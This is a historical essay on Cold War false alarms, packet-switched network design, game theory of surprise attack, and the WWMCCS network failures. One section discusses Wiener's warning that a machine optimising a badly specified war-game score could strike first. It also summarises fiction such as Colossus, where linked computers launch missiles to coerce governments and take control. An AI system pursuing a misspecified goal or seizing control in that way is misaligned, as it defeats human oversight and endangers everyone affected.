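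To the people watching, the noise looked like enemy jamming, which commanders regarded as a possible act of war. British radar operators had also mistaken solar noise for jamming in the Second World War. SAC prepared bombers for take-off but did not launch them. NORAD's headquarters housed a small Air Force unit of solar forecasters, which had started in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer. The unit used reports from solar observatories to persuade senior officers there that the sun was the likely cause.

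Accounts differ on how quickly this settled the matter. Al Buckles, a duty controller at SAC, recalled in National Geographic that he and his colleagues decided on a natural cause after about ten minutes. Knipp told CBS News that SAC was putting more aircraft on alert while the forecasters were still trying to convince the chain of command. The two may be describing different moments in an afternoon of repeated bursts. Much of the story rests on the memories of retired officers, some of whom are Knipp's co-authors. Air Force documents from the early 1980s confirm a "near incident" in which outside agencies made poorly informed decisions, but they omit the details.

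The storm disturbed all three radar sites, though they were thousands of miles apart. It also disrupted the long-distance radio that SAC used to control its bombers in flight. Knipp and colleagues point out that if the bombers had taken off, SAC might have found it difficult or impossible to recall them. The observatories were a useful check because they measured the sun directly and did not depend on the radars. The Air Force soon expanded its solar forecasting.

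### Networks without a centre

Baran began briefing Air Force audiences on his idea in the summer of 1961, a few months before the Colorado outage. RAND published the full study, *On Distributed Communications*, in eleven volumes in 1964. In the first volume, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred stations could keep communicating after a nuclear attack.

In a centralised network, every station connects to one central node, and destroying that node cuts all the stations off from each other. A decentralised network links several of these star-shaped networks, so losing one node doesn't disable the whole network, but losing a few well-chosen nodes does. A distributed network has no centre, and each node connects to several neighbours, like the knots in a fishing net, so a message can take many different paths.

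Baran described the density of the mesh by its redundancy level. A level-one network has the fewest links that can connect every node, and a level-two network has twice as many. For example, connecting 324 nodes takes at least 323 links. A square grid of the same nodes, with 18 rows and 18 columns and each node linked to its horizontal and vertical neighbours, has 612 links, which is close to level two.

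Baran tested grids of this size on a computer by destroying nodes at random and counting the survivors in the largest group that was still connected. He treated smaller groups as lost, even if their stations were undamaged, because they could no longer act with the rest. If each node has a 50 per cent chance of destruction, no network can keep more than about half its stations on average. Baran wanted to know how many more it would lose through broken connections.

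Baran found that at redundancy levels of about three, even very heavy attacks caused almost no extra loss, and that levels beyond three or four added little protection. A centralised network would do much worse under the same random attack, because half the time it would lose its central node and therefore every connection. A deliberate attacker would need to hit only that node.

Each curve had a sharp break, however, beyond which a slightly heavier attack split the mesh into small, isolated groups. Later mathematics shows roughly where this happens. In an endless square grid, at level two, the large connected group disappears once more than about 41 per cent of the nodes are destroyed at random. Adding one diagonal link to each square raises the level to three and the break to 50 per cent.

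Baran also considered an attacker who aimed to cut the network in two by destroying a row of 32 links. If each weapon had an even chance of hitting, the attacker would need 288 weapons, nine per link, for a better than 90 per cent chance of success. With nine per link, the chance of breaking all 32 is (1 − 0.5⁹)³², or about 94 per cent. Even if the attack succeeded, almost half the original stations would remain connected on one side of the cut.

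Links that were out of service half the time did little harm to the network when all the nodes were working. Baran therefore suggested low-cost microwave relays on short towers, with very little standby equipment. The links had to be digital, because a relay can restore a weakened digital signal, whereas distortion in an analogue signal builds up from relay to relay.

### How messages would find a way round the damage

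The usual approach was to choose a few backup routes in advance. Baran simulated this too, giving each pair of stations three separate paths, and found a marked loss of communication even when the nodes or links were only somewhat unreliable. A path fails if any one of its relays is destroyed. If a path runs through ten relays and each has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, the whole path has an 11 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one of three such paths survives is only 29 per cent. A network that chooses its route after the damage can form a path from any relays and links that survive.

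Baran divided all traffic into standard "message blocks" of perhaps 1,024 bits. Most of each block held the message, and the rest held the sender's and receiver's addresses, error-detection bits, and a "handover number" that started at zero and rose by one each time a node passed the block on.

The nodes used these numbers to choose routes. If blocks from station E arrived on one link with a handover number of 7 and on another with a higher number, the first link was the shorter route from E, and presumably the shorter route back. Each node kept a table of these numbers for every station and sent each block out on the link with the lowest number for its destination. If that link was busy or destroyed, the node used the next best instead of waiting. Baran called this "hot-potato" routing because each node passed on each block as fast as it could.

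The tables also had to change when links broke or came back, so a node moved its figure part of the way towards each new number instead of keeping the lowest it had ever received. In a simulation that started 49 nodes with blank tables, they located every station within a second and were soon sending traffic efficiently. The network had no control centre for an enemy to destroy, and no node needed a map of the whole network.

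### Less reason to fire early

Baran hoped that his distributed network would make war less likely. In the early 1960s a first strike might have cut American leaders off from their forces, and the Soviet Union had a similar problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Baran reasoned that leaders who knew they could hit back under almost any circumstances would be less inclined to rush into nuclear war. They could wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Baran left most of the work unclassified and did not mind if the Soviet Union copied it, since a more secure opponent would also have less reason to fire early.

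The argument is sound but incomplete, because a surviving network is useful only if someone survives to give an order and some weapons survive to carry it out. Wainstein and colleagues report that in the early 1960s planners seem to have regarded the bombers' 15-minute alert as a stopgap. They expected missiles that could survive an attack, such as Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris, to make quick reaction less important. But bombers remained a large part of the force throughout the decade, and those on the ground had to take off before an attack arrived, however good the communications were.

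RAND formally proposed the network to the Air Force in 1965. The Air Force backed it strongly, although AT&T thought it could not work. The job would have gone to the Defense Communications Agency, which ran long-distance communications for all the services. Baran and some senior defence officials doubted the agency had the technical skill. They preferred to shelve the project, because a botched attempt would have given opponents proof that the network was impossible.

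The ARPANET, a computer network that the Defense Department's research agency began building in 1969, used the same method. Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that built its switching nodes, wrote in *A History of the ARPANET* (1981) that the network's purpose was to let research centres share computers and programs. The company credits Baran with important earlier theory but does not list surviving a nuclear attack among the network's objectives.

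### Wrong data from working nodes

Baran's simulations covered nodes destroyed by an enemy and links that had failed. His design would have helped in the 1961 outage, when the equipment at both ends worked and SAC needed only another path. It offered no protection against a working station that sent false information. The error-detecting bits in a block could show that noise had garbled it on the way, but not whether the original message was true. Moorestown's report of a simulated missile would have passed this check, and the network would have delivered it.

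The routing tables had a similar weakness. Suppose a node's figure for the route to station E is 7, and the node moves that figure a quarter of the way towards each new number it receives. If a faulty neighbour keeps passing on blocks from E with a handover number of zero, the figure falls to 5.25, then to 3.9, and after seven blocks it is below one. The node then sends its traffic for E to the faulty neighbour. An occasional error would do little harm, because each one moves the figure only part of the way. The ARPANET used different routing rules, but in 1980 corrupted routing messages spread from node to node and brought the whole network down.

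## Essays and fiction about war started by machines, 1958 to 1970

A computer can receive true data, work perfectly and still cause a disaster if its makers gave it the wrong goal. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave this warning in a December 1959 lecture. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

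### A machine that wins the wrong game

Wiener's evidence was an IBM program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move by counting such things as pieces won and freedom to move, multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding up the results. They then play the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to those that best fit the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, the checkers program could beat the man who had written it. Wiener concluded that its programmer no longer fully controlled it, because he could no longer predict its moves or even its weights.

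The program was still clumsy at finishing off an opponent. It used one strategy for the whole game, which worked much better on a crowded board than on one with a few pieces left.

Wiener thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, since humanity would probably not survive enough of them. It would have to learn from war games, as staff officers did, and it would aim for whatever the rules defined as winning. If the rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" while destroying the country.

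Suppose a war game awards one point for every enemy missile base destroyed, subtracts one for every base lost, and ignores cities. A player who strikes first, destroys 90 bases and loses 40 scores 50 points, even if both countries lose all their cities. Peace scores zero, so a machine that has learned the game well will strike. The popular 1983 film *WarGames* featured a similar machine.

People could correct the mistake only if they noticed it in time. Wiener compared the operators of a very fast machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. The operators might have a working off switch and still not know when to use it. In a slower example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener advised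 people to be quite sure of the purpose before starting any machine that nobody can interrupt.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* later in 1960. He held that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its makers' intentions, or lesser aims that it derives from those intentions by rules its makers wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He did not change his mind about Wiener, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* he praised an older paper of Wiener's as level-headed, in contrast to later work such as the 1960 article.

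Samuel was right about where a machine's goals come from, but this does not answer Wiener. In the war game above, the machine follows its makers' instructions exactly, and the fault is in the instructions. The two men disagreed about whether makers can state their intentions completely and catch their mistakes in time. Samuel could stop his program between moves, but a commander with 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack would have had much less chance to reconsider.

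Wiener guessed that the military was probably already using automatic machines that did not learn. SAGE roughly fits this description because its program was fixed. No defence computer of the time learned a war policy from games or had the authority to start a war.

### Fear on both sides

Fear of each other might also lead two countries into a war that neither wants. The economist Thomas Schelling compared them to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Each would prefer that nobody shoots, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether this fear could build on itself if both sides were rational. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980).

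Schelling gave each outcome a value. In the table, the first number in each cell is the value to country A and the second is the value to country B.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, so two rational countries that understand the table will not attack. But a country that expects an attack does better by attacking too, because it then gets 0 instead of −0.5.

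Schelling then supposed that a country may attack even after deciding to hold back, with a probability *p* that both sides know. The cause might be madness, a mistaken launch or a secret preference for war. If both countries have the same *p* and both intend to hold back, each has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)². Cases where only one attacks cancel out, because each country is as likely to be the attacker as the victim. A country that attacks while the other intends to hold back has an expected payoff of 0.5 × (1 − *p*).

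| Chance that a country attacks against its own policy | Value of holding back | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

This did not produce the spiral of fear that Schelling was looking for. Both countries hold back below 50 per cent, leaving the danger unchanged, and both attack at once above it. Their guesses about each other's thinking make no difference, because if the known risk is too small to justify an attack, neither has any reason to fear that the other will attack out of fear.

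However, one unreliable country is enough to cause a war. If the risk is 80 per cent for one country and 20 per cent for the other, the more reliable country attacks in self-defence. The unreliable one foresees this and attacks too, although it would have preferred peace.

A spiral can develop if fear makes each side more likely to attack by mistake. Fear makes people with guns more likely to shoot by mistake, and Schelling saw that it could have a similar effect on governments that rely on warning systems. Such a system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. With the same equipment, a commander who demands less evidence before retaliating will miss fewer real attacks but react to more false alarms. A more frightened government will therefore accept a higher risk of attacking by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to do the same.

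For example, suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken attack when it feels safe, and adds half of the other side's current chance to that 2 per cent. Both figures rise from 2 to 3 per cent, then to 3.5, and settle at 4. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, the figures settle at 20 per cent. If each adds all of it, the figures never settle. In the 1980s the political scientist Paul Bracken applied similar reasoning to entire networks of forces on alert.

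Both sides would gain by making their warning systems less sensitive, but neither could check that the other had done so, because sensitivity depends largely on how long a commander is willing to wait, which no inspector can see. Schelling found that two equally dangerous countries might be better off with no warning systems. More practically, he suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's system.

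He also showed that a country can gain by giving up its own ability to attack by surprise. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it will attack irrationally and a 60 per cent chance that its opponent will. Attacking is worth 0.2 to it and holding back is worth 0.12, so it attacks. Its opponent attacks too, and both end up with 0. If it could not attack by surprise, attacking would be worth 0 and holding back 0.08, so it would hold back and be better off.

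The numbers are invented, and no government knows its opponent's *p*. But the model does identify what would make an attack tempting. By Schelling's general rule, an attack pays when the odds of being attacked, *p*/(1 − *p*), are greater than

(value of peace − value of a surprise attack) / (value of both attacking − value of being the victim).

In the first table this ratio is 0.5/0.5, or even odds. If a country's forces could survive a first strike, so that being the victim was worth −0.05 instead of −0.5, the ratio would rise to 10. The country would then have to be about 91 per cent sure of an attack before striking first made sense. This argument for secure forces is the same one Baran made for secure communications.

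### Accidents and decisions

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for general readers, Schelling (1960) complained that analysts had left accidental war to the novelists. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, larger countries retaliate against the wrong enemies, and soon nobody can stop the war. Schelling thought this was too easy and preferred Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, in which a SAC general who believes war is inevitable tries to force the United States to strike first. He did not think SAC really worked as Bryant described, but he found the book more thoughtful than any nonfiction on how a war might start.

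Schelling objected to the usual idea of accidental war because he thought decisions, rather than accidents, cause wars. An accident can lead to a disastrous decision if leaders believe they will lose by waiting. He therefore distinguished forces that have many accidents from forces likely to turn an accident into a war. Bombers kept in the air might crash more often than bombers on the ground, but leaders who knew that part of their force was safe in the air could take more time to check whether an alarm was real, and their opponents could be calmer too.

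*Accidental Nuclear War and Russell's "Early Warning"* (Perkins, 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons safety, cites a 1958 RAND study that led SAC to expect about twelve B-52 crashes a year. In January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over North Carolina with two four-megaton bombs on board. One bomb came down by parachute, and two of its three safety mechanisms failed. SAC ended airborne alert after the crash near Thule in 1968.

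Like the study group that advised the Air Force in 1960, Schelling preferred missiles that could survive an attack over better radars that would allow a quick reaction. He also wanted the two governments to have a way to tell each other that an accident had happened, and a plan for standing down together afterwards, since whichever side stood down first would be vulnerable.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted both sides to give up their nuclear weapons. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) argued that radar operators had mistaken flocks of birds and the moon for Soviet missiles, and that sooner or later nobody would discover such a mistake in time. He wrote that war by mistake was unlikely in any one month but almost certain if the Cold War went on long enough.

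The arithmetic depends on the monthly chance of war, which Russell did not know. If that chance is *p* and never changes, the chance of at least one war in *n* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The Cold War lasted about 30 more years, or 360 months. A monthly risk of 1 per cent would have made war 97 per cent likely in that time, while 0.01 per cent would have made it 3.5 per cent likely. The risk also rises in a crisis and falls when governments improve their safeguards.

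Russell also got some facts wrong. He wrote that bombers had set off after false alarms and that their commanders had recalled them just in time. But NORAD and SAC had both treated the moon echoes as a false alarm, and bombers under positive control did not need a recall to turn back.

The accidents revealed since then support Russell's claim that mistakes were common, but not his view that war was almost certain, though Perkins thinks they fully justify his fears. Russell had better sources than his critics assumed, including a 1960 report from Ohio State University, *Accidental War: Some Dangers in the 1960's*. He wrote the introduction when the report was published in 1962.

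*Accidental War*, a 1962 essay by Goldstein and Miller, sorts the possible causes of accidental war into human error, mechanical failure and political misunderstanding. Goldstein and Miller worried less about a defective weapon than about the judgment of the people in charge. They admitted that nobody could calculate the probabilities, but they expected the danger to multiply as fast as the weapons did. Schelling had already questioned whether more weapons meant more danger. He pointed out that governments could reduce accidents by spending more on control and communications, and that a small, vulnerable force might make its owner quicker to fire than a large, secure one.

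The Western Socialist's *Accidental Mistake?* (1962) quotes a story by the journalist Arthur Hadley, published in the *Toronto Star* the previous October, about the kind of mechanical failure that worried the public. Hadley wrote that in the spring of 1960, officers sitting down to dinner at a BOMARC base on the Atlantic coast looked out of the window and saw that a nuclear missile had raised itself to fire, with fumes coming from its tail. They ran out, pulled wires and threw switches until it was safe.

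Hadley's account resembles Earnest's later story of a BOMARC that rose by itself near Washington. Hadley does not name the base or give a cause, so he may have heard about a different missile. But he was writing within two years of the event, and his account makes it more likely that a BOMARC did rise by itself at an operational base. The officers immediately assumed it was an accident and not the start of a war, which fits Schelling's point about decisions.

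Hadley also wrote that engineers worried that squirrels would chew through the cables of the future Minuteman missile. A chewed cable would usually go dead rather than carry a valid firing signal, but dead lines had already surprised BOMARC's engineers.

### *Fail-Safe* and its critics

*Fail-Safe*, a 1962 bestseller by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, begins with a fault of this kind. According to EBSCO's *Fail-Safe by Eugene Burdick*, an unidentified aircraft on the radar puts SAC on alert, and a malfunction then sends a group of bombers towards Moscow. A box in each aircraft shows the crew what looks like a genuine attack order. Soviet jamming at first keeps SAC from reaching the crews, who have been trained to ignore any voice that calls them back once they have flown on. One bomber gets through, and the president has an American bomber destroy New York to convince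 the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident and prevent a general war.

*Time* magazine replied that SAC's bombers carried no such box. Under positive control, a bomber turned back at the fail-safe point unless its pilot heard an order to go on. The order was a complex series of coded messages that needed the president's approval and checks at several levels of command. *Time* accused Burdick and Wheeler of reversing the fail-safe principle.

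Under the turn-back rule, bombers that received no order to attack turned back, so a broken radio or a dead relay station could not send them to Moscow. But in the novel the equipment produces a false order, and the rule would not stop a crew that believed such an order was real. Only the codes and the checks could do that. They were much stronger protection than BOMARC had against noise on its lines, because random noise is very unlikely to resemble several spoken messages and pass every check.

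*Time*'s claim about the president's control is also too strong if extended to all nuclear weapons. Perkins notes that during the Berlin crisis of 1961, some NATO commanders had advance authority to use them in an emergency. This authority did not cover SAC's bombers, and it concerned deliberate human orders, not faulty equipment.

Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, called the novel *Fail-Safe* "intellectually scandalous" in a review for the *New Leader*, which he expanded into a short book, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. The critic Robert Brustein mocked Hook's book in his review of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, because he thought it absurd to answer a shoddy fantasy with pages of technical argument. Hook (1964) objected that Brustein had admitted the fantasy was shoddy, and had also described a 27-page essay as more than eighty pages long. Brustein apologised for the page count,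 though he said the book had seemed much longer, in a reply that also addressed Josephson, Pickard and colleagues, readers at Columbia University who had complained about his tone.

The best defense of Hook is a letter in The New York Review of Books (1964). Its writer argued that Hook was trying to stop a bestseller from spreading a harmful idea about how the United States controlled its weapons, not judging the novel as literature. Burdick had invited this kind of criticism. When the editor Norman Cousins asked him whether such an accident was possible, he said he thought it was inevitable. That was a claim about real equipment, so the details of the equipment matter.

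*Fail-Safe* was more accurate about the people than about the machines. A crew near its target would have had good reason to distrust a voice telling it to turn back. *How Safe is Fail-Safe?* (1963), a review in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, found the plot's chain of coincidences unbelievable. It drew the more useful warning that other countries might have much simpler controls than the Americans, and that a single human error there might be enough to start a war.

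### Computers that take command

Stories about machines that turn on their makers are much older than the computer. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey from Ithaca College, traces the idea to Samuel Butler in 1872. In the late 1960s, novelists wrote about such machines controlling nuclear weapons.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the 1970 film based on it, the United States hands control of its missiles to a computer because its leaders believe a machine without emotions will never fire in panic. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar computer, called Guardian. The two machines demand a connection and develop a common language. When the governments cut the line, the machines launch missiles until it is restored, and from then on they rule both countries.

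Real defence computers exchanged data without waiting for people, as in the crosstelling between SAGE centres. But all such links joined parts of one side's own system, and engineers had to agree on the format of every message in advance. The computers could not have invented a language to exchange data with a Soviet machine, and they had no goals that would have led them to try. American missile crews, not computers, controlled the launch of the Minuteman force.

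The motive for building Colossus is more realistic than the computer's behaviour. Its makers want retaliation to be certain and free from human weakness. Schelling had described the same temptation in 1960, when he wrote that a leader might be too indecisive, or too wise, to act as quickly as a computer. He thought the solution was a force that could wait for the leader to decide. Jones's characters instead take the decision away from the leader. They also seal the computer off from sabotage, which makes it impossible to switch off.

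In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a huge underground computer to run a war that has become too complicated for people. One of the computers becomes conscious and absorbs the other two. It hates the people who made it, so it kills everyone except five survivors, whom it keeps alive to torture.

SAGE too was built because battles were becoming too fast for people, but the rest of Ellison's story had no counterpart in the equipment of the 1960s. An AN/FSQ-7 repeated a fixed cycle of calculations and could not develop hatred. Wiener's machine is a more plausible danger because a badly chosen score and the authority to act on it would be enough for it to cause harm, even without consciousness or hatred.

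## The WWMCCS network and the ARPANET collapse, 1962 to 1981

In the 1970s the United States joined the computers of its main military headquarters into a packet-switched network. During an exercise in March 1977, 62 per cent of recorded attempts to use it failed. The ARPANET, the research network it copied, was much more reliable, yet in October 1980 faulty hardware in one part of it made the whole network unusable for several hours. The danger was that commanders would lose the military network in a crisis, when they most needed it to exchange plans and find out which forces were available. These failures could not have caused a false alert, because neither network carried missile warnings.

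### A system that existed mainly on paper

Robert McNamara created WWMCCS by a secret directive in October 1962 because the Cuban missile crisis had exposed serious gaps in American communications. President Kennedy could not tell South American leaders what he planned because the State Department's system was overloaded, and a shortage of secure circuits let the Soviet Union intercept messages about the blockade of Cuba. Pearson thinks the Soviet government almost certainly knew of the blockade several hours before Kennedy announced it on television.

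The directive made the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, responsible for merging the existing sensors, command posts, computers and communication lines into one system, but gave them no money or permanent staff to do it. The Army, Navy and Air Force kept control of their budgets and continued to buy what suited their own missions. Pearson writes that WWMCCS was essentially a "bureaucratic fiction" for years.

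The weakness of WWMCCS showed in April 1969, when North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft with 31 men on board. An Army station in South Korea had been tracking the fighters and sent three increasingly urgent reports. The first took 1 hour 16 minutes to reach the Pentagon, the second 3 hours 4 minutes and the third 38 minutes. A fourth message, of the highest priority, arrived in about ten minutes, but the station did not send it until almost an hour after the aircraft had vanished from radar.

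The fourth message showed that the equipment could work quickly. Pearson attributes the other delays to officials at each relay point, who apparently did not want to be responsible for reporting a shootdown while any doubt remained. Unlike a tightly coupled system, WWMCCS had so much slack that the news came too late to be useful.

### Why the Pentagon bought Honeywells

By the late 1960s WWMCCS had 158 computer systems of 16 makes, at 81 sites, using 32 programming languages. Simple questions took a long time to answer. When McNamara wanted to know how many bombs were available for Vietnam, he reportedly had to have 14 generals telephone air bases around the world. The Pacific commander needed 32 hours to count his own forces accurately.

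Identical computers could solve several of these problems. Commands could exchange data and programs, and staff would need to learn only one type of machine. If an attack destroyed some headquarters, the surviving ones could pool their spare parts and staff. Early work on the ARPANET also suggested that the computers might eventually form a network. A single large order would be cheaper, but every command's computers would then have the same weaknesses.

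The worst of these problems was that the Pentagon's specification called for batch processing. A batch computer runs jobs in sequence and loads each whole program into main memory before starting it. This suits a payroll office, which can leave its jobs to run overnight. An interactive computer divides its time among many users, so a short question does not have to wait for a long job to finish.

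Suppose nine jobs of six minutes each are waiting when a duty officer asks a question that takes the computer one second to answer. On a strict batch machine, he waits 54 minutes. If the machine instead works on all ten tasks in turn, for a tenth of a second each, he has his answer in about ten seconds. The WWMCCS computers could not easily switch between tasks like this, because each switch meant moving a whole program in or out of memory. Some programs were so large that only one fit at a time.

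Batch programs were also bad at answering specific questions. Colonel Perry Nuhn, who managed information systems at the Pentagon, gave the example of hijackers landing an airliner in a desert. A commander would want to know which nearby airfields had fuel and long enough runways. The computer might print everything it held on every airfield in several countries, and his staff would have to search the list by hand.

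In August 1970 General Seth McKee, the commander of NORAD, asked the Air Force to delay the order for standard computers until the specification met his need for immediate answers. The Air Force overruled him and required NORAD to use the standard machines too. Several manufacturers were already selling comparable interactive computers, including Honeywell, which won the contract in October 1971 with its 6000 series.

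The Pentagon bought 35 systems for $46 million, about half of what it had earlier expected to pay. GAO suspected that Honeywell had bid below cost and planned to make its profit on later additions. Many additions followed, and the standard computers began to differ almost as soon as they were in place. Commands that ran short of memory bought more, in different amounts, and then often could not send data to sites with less.

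### The prototype network

PWIN, the prototype network, began with three sites: the Atlantic Command in Norfolk, a technical centre in Reston, Virginia, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The Defense Communications Agency (DCA) managed it. For its packet-switching part, the designers copied the ARPANET as directly as they could.

A user typed a message at a terminal connected to the local Honeywell computer. The Honeywell could not do packet switching, so it passed the message to a minicomputer called an interface message processor, or IMP, which cut it into packets of 1,000 bits. An encryption device scrambled the packets, and a modem sent them down the line. At the other end, similar equipment reversed the process. At least five different programs had to work together to deliver a message.

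A message depended on 11 pieces of equipment: a host computer, a front-end processor, an IMP, an encryption device and a modem at each end, plus the line between them. A chain this long is unreliable even when each part is fairly good. If each part works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 90 per cent of the time. If each works 92 per cent of the time, the chain works only 40 per cent of the time. Software errors reduce these figures further.

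### What the tests found

In the network's first full test, early in 1975, about half of all communications failed. DCA planned a demonstration for June 1976, and its staff practised for weeks without completing a full run. The agency had to postpone the main trials from July to September and October. Some officials said afterwards that the network had helped headquarters to plan together and exchange data faster. But several commands called the network's reliability a "critical problem", and by some accounts the data transfers had never worked.

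The Joint Chiefs then used PWIN in Prime Target 77, an exercise held from 1 to 16 March 1977. Six sites took part and used the network mainly for typed conferences and data transfers. Four of them counted the sessions that hardware or software faults cut short.

| Command | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Command | 124 | 54 | 44% |
| Atlantic Command | 295 | 132 | 45% |
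| Tactical Air Command | 63 | 44 | 70% |
| Readiness Command | 290 | 247 | 85% |
| All four | 772 | 477 | 62% |

Readiness Command, in Florida, had more than half of the failures. At the other three commands, 48 per cent of attempts failed, so even without the worst site the network was no better than two years earlier. The count may exaggerate the number of separate faults, because a user who retries during one long breakdown adds a failure each time. But Pearson reports that the breakdowns lasted longer and spread more widely than in the previous autumn's trials.

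### One site's failure and everyone's patches

During Prime Target, the whole network seemed to go down whenever one site did. Packet switching should have prevented this, because it lets the other nodes route their data around a failed one.

DCA studied the network after the exercise and found some of the causes of its failures. To save money, the designers had given each site only one connection to the network, through one Honeywell computer and one IMP. If either machine stopped, everyone at that site lost the network. The IMPs stopped during electrical storms or when the voltage varied. Few sites had staff who could restart them, and some of the spare parts were defective.

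This accounts for the loss of one site but not of the others, which were probably relying on something stored in the failed computer. Packet switching can find another route to a working computer but cannot replace one that has failed. If one command's Honeywell runs a conference for six headquarters, all six lose the conference when it stops. The Honeywells also used the same network software, so an error that stopped one could have stopped others in the same circumstances.

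Engineers had tried to make the batch software handle network traffic by adding patches, or small corrections to the program. Soon there were so many that DCA officials worried about them almost as much as the original faults. The studies found that many patches also contained errors and caused repeated failures that nobody could explain.

This often happens when programmers repair a large program in a hurry. Each patch changes something that other parts of the program, including earlier patches, may depend on. Ten patches form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 40 patches form 780. Nobody can test that many pairs in a few weeks. A patch that works at one site may also fail at another with a different amount of memory.

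### John Bradley's warning

John Bradley, a civilian computer expert at DCA, had argued since 1973 that PWIN might never work as promised. The network's own test director had also warned that such a complex design might fail often, and the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, raised serious concerns in April 1974. DCA's managers at first replied that PWIN was only an experiment, but the Joint Chiefs summoned them and made clear that they expected a working network.

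DCA moved Bradley to clerical duties in 1974, but he kept sending memos to its senior officials. After Prime Target he bypassed them and went to the White House, where he met Colonel Robert Rosenberg of the National Security Council. At Rosenberg's request, Bradley put his concerns in a two-page letter on 29 April 1977. Two months later DCA dismissed him for "inefficiency, resistance to competent authority, and making false and misleading statements".

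The charge of false statements is hard to reconcile with the agency's own tests, which had shown failure rates of around half or worse. The tests cannot settle the other two charges, which concern his conduct. On 18 July 1977 the Joint Chiefs approved PWIN for regular operation as WIN, with no change to its hardware or software.

### The case for fixing the network while using it

The Joint Chiefs had a serious argument for their position. Albert Babbitt, the chief engineer of WWMCCS, said that nobody could completely specify a command system at the start, because technology and the outside world would change while engineers were building it. The Air Force had tried to do so with 465L, SAC's control system, and removing the errors from its software had taken years. In 1978 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, recommended an "evolutionary" approach,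 in which the military would start with a basic system, let people use it, and improve it in steps as they learned what they needed.

Pearson is sceptical, pointing out that banks and airlines also run complicated systems in a changing world but still plan ahead and hold managers responsible for the results. He suspects that the armed services liked the evolutionary approach because it left them in control and let them ask Congress for a small sum at first and more later.

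Earnest had also wanted to build in small steps, but only with proof that each one worked. The Joint Chiefs adopted the small steps without requiring that proof. After Prime Target, a bad result led to expansion rather than the change of plan that gradual improvement depends on.

WIN's first large trial was Nifty Nugget, a month-long war game in the autumn of 1978 in which the United States had to send 400,000 troops to an imaginary war in Europe. The network often responded slowly, and the Honeywell computers could not handle the exercise on top of their routine work. The mobilisation plans in the computers were also rigid. When commanders unexpectedly sent a Marine unit to Iceland, staff had to take the plans out of the computer and recalculate them by hand, losing six days of airlift.

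Some of what went wrong was due to staffing, not computers. The only official responsible for receiving civilian evacuees from the war zone had retired just before the game, and nobody had replaced him, so almost a million simulated evacuees turned up at Army bases.

A real crisis came in November 1978, when followers of the preacher Jim Jones murdered a visiting US congressman, Leo Ryan, in Guyana. More than 900 people then died of poisoning at Jones's settlement, some of them forced to take the poison. The Joint Chiefs considered sending a force and held a conference over WIN with Readiness Command, whose computer in Florida hosted it. A thunderstorm briefly cut the power there. When the power returned, the computer still listed the Joint Chiefs' team as signed on and blocked them from signing on again. Specialists at the Pentagon solved the problem by inventing a new code name for the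 team, which by then had been out of contact for more than an hour.

In a related incident, an officer at the National Military Command Center tried to join the conference and saw the message "Remote Host Dead". He phoned Florida and learned that the computer there was working perfectly. After 20 minutes he realised that the fault was in WIN's own line, and he reached the computer by a line outside the network.

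The Pentagon responded to press criticism by pointing out that WIN's 12 nodes had been available 95.5 per cent of the time, on average, during the crisis. At that rate, if the nodes failed independently, any given pair would both have been working 91 per cent of the time, and all 12 only 58 per cent. The figure may also have left out the most harmful fault, since a computer that is running but does not let the Joint Chiefs connect can still count as available.

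### The auditors, the Pentagon and Honeywell

After his dismissal, Bradley took his case to reporters. Congress noticed their articles and asked GAO to investigate. GAO published its findings in December 1979 without comments from the Pentagon and Honeywell, which arrived too late to include. It answered both in a follow-up, *Evaluation of Vendor and Department of Defense Comments* (1980).

GAO concluded that after almost 30 years of using computers for command and control, the Pentagon had still not worked out what information its commanders needed and had bought computers unsuited to the work. No single person or office was responsible for the programme's budget or management. As a result, the computers did not give commanders the support they needed, particularly in a crisis. GAO wanted one manager for the whole programme and an end to the evolutionary approach, and it advised Congress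 to consider withholding money until both changes were made.

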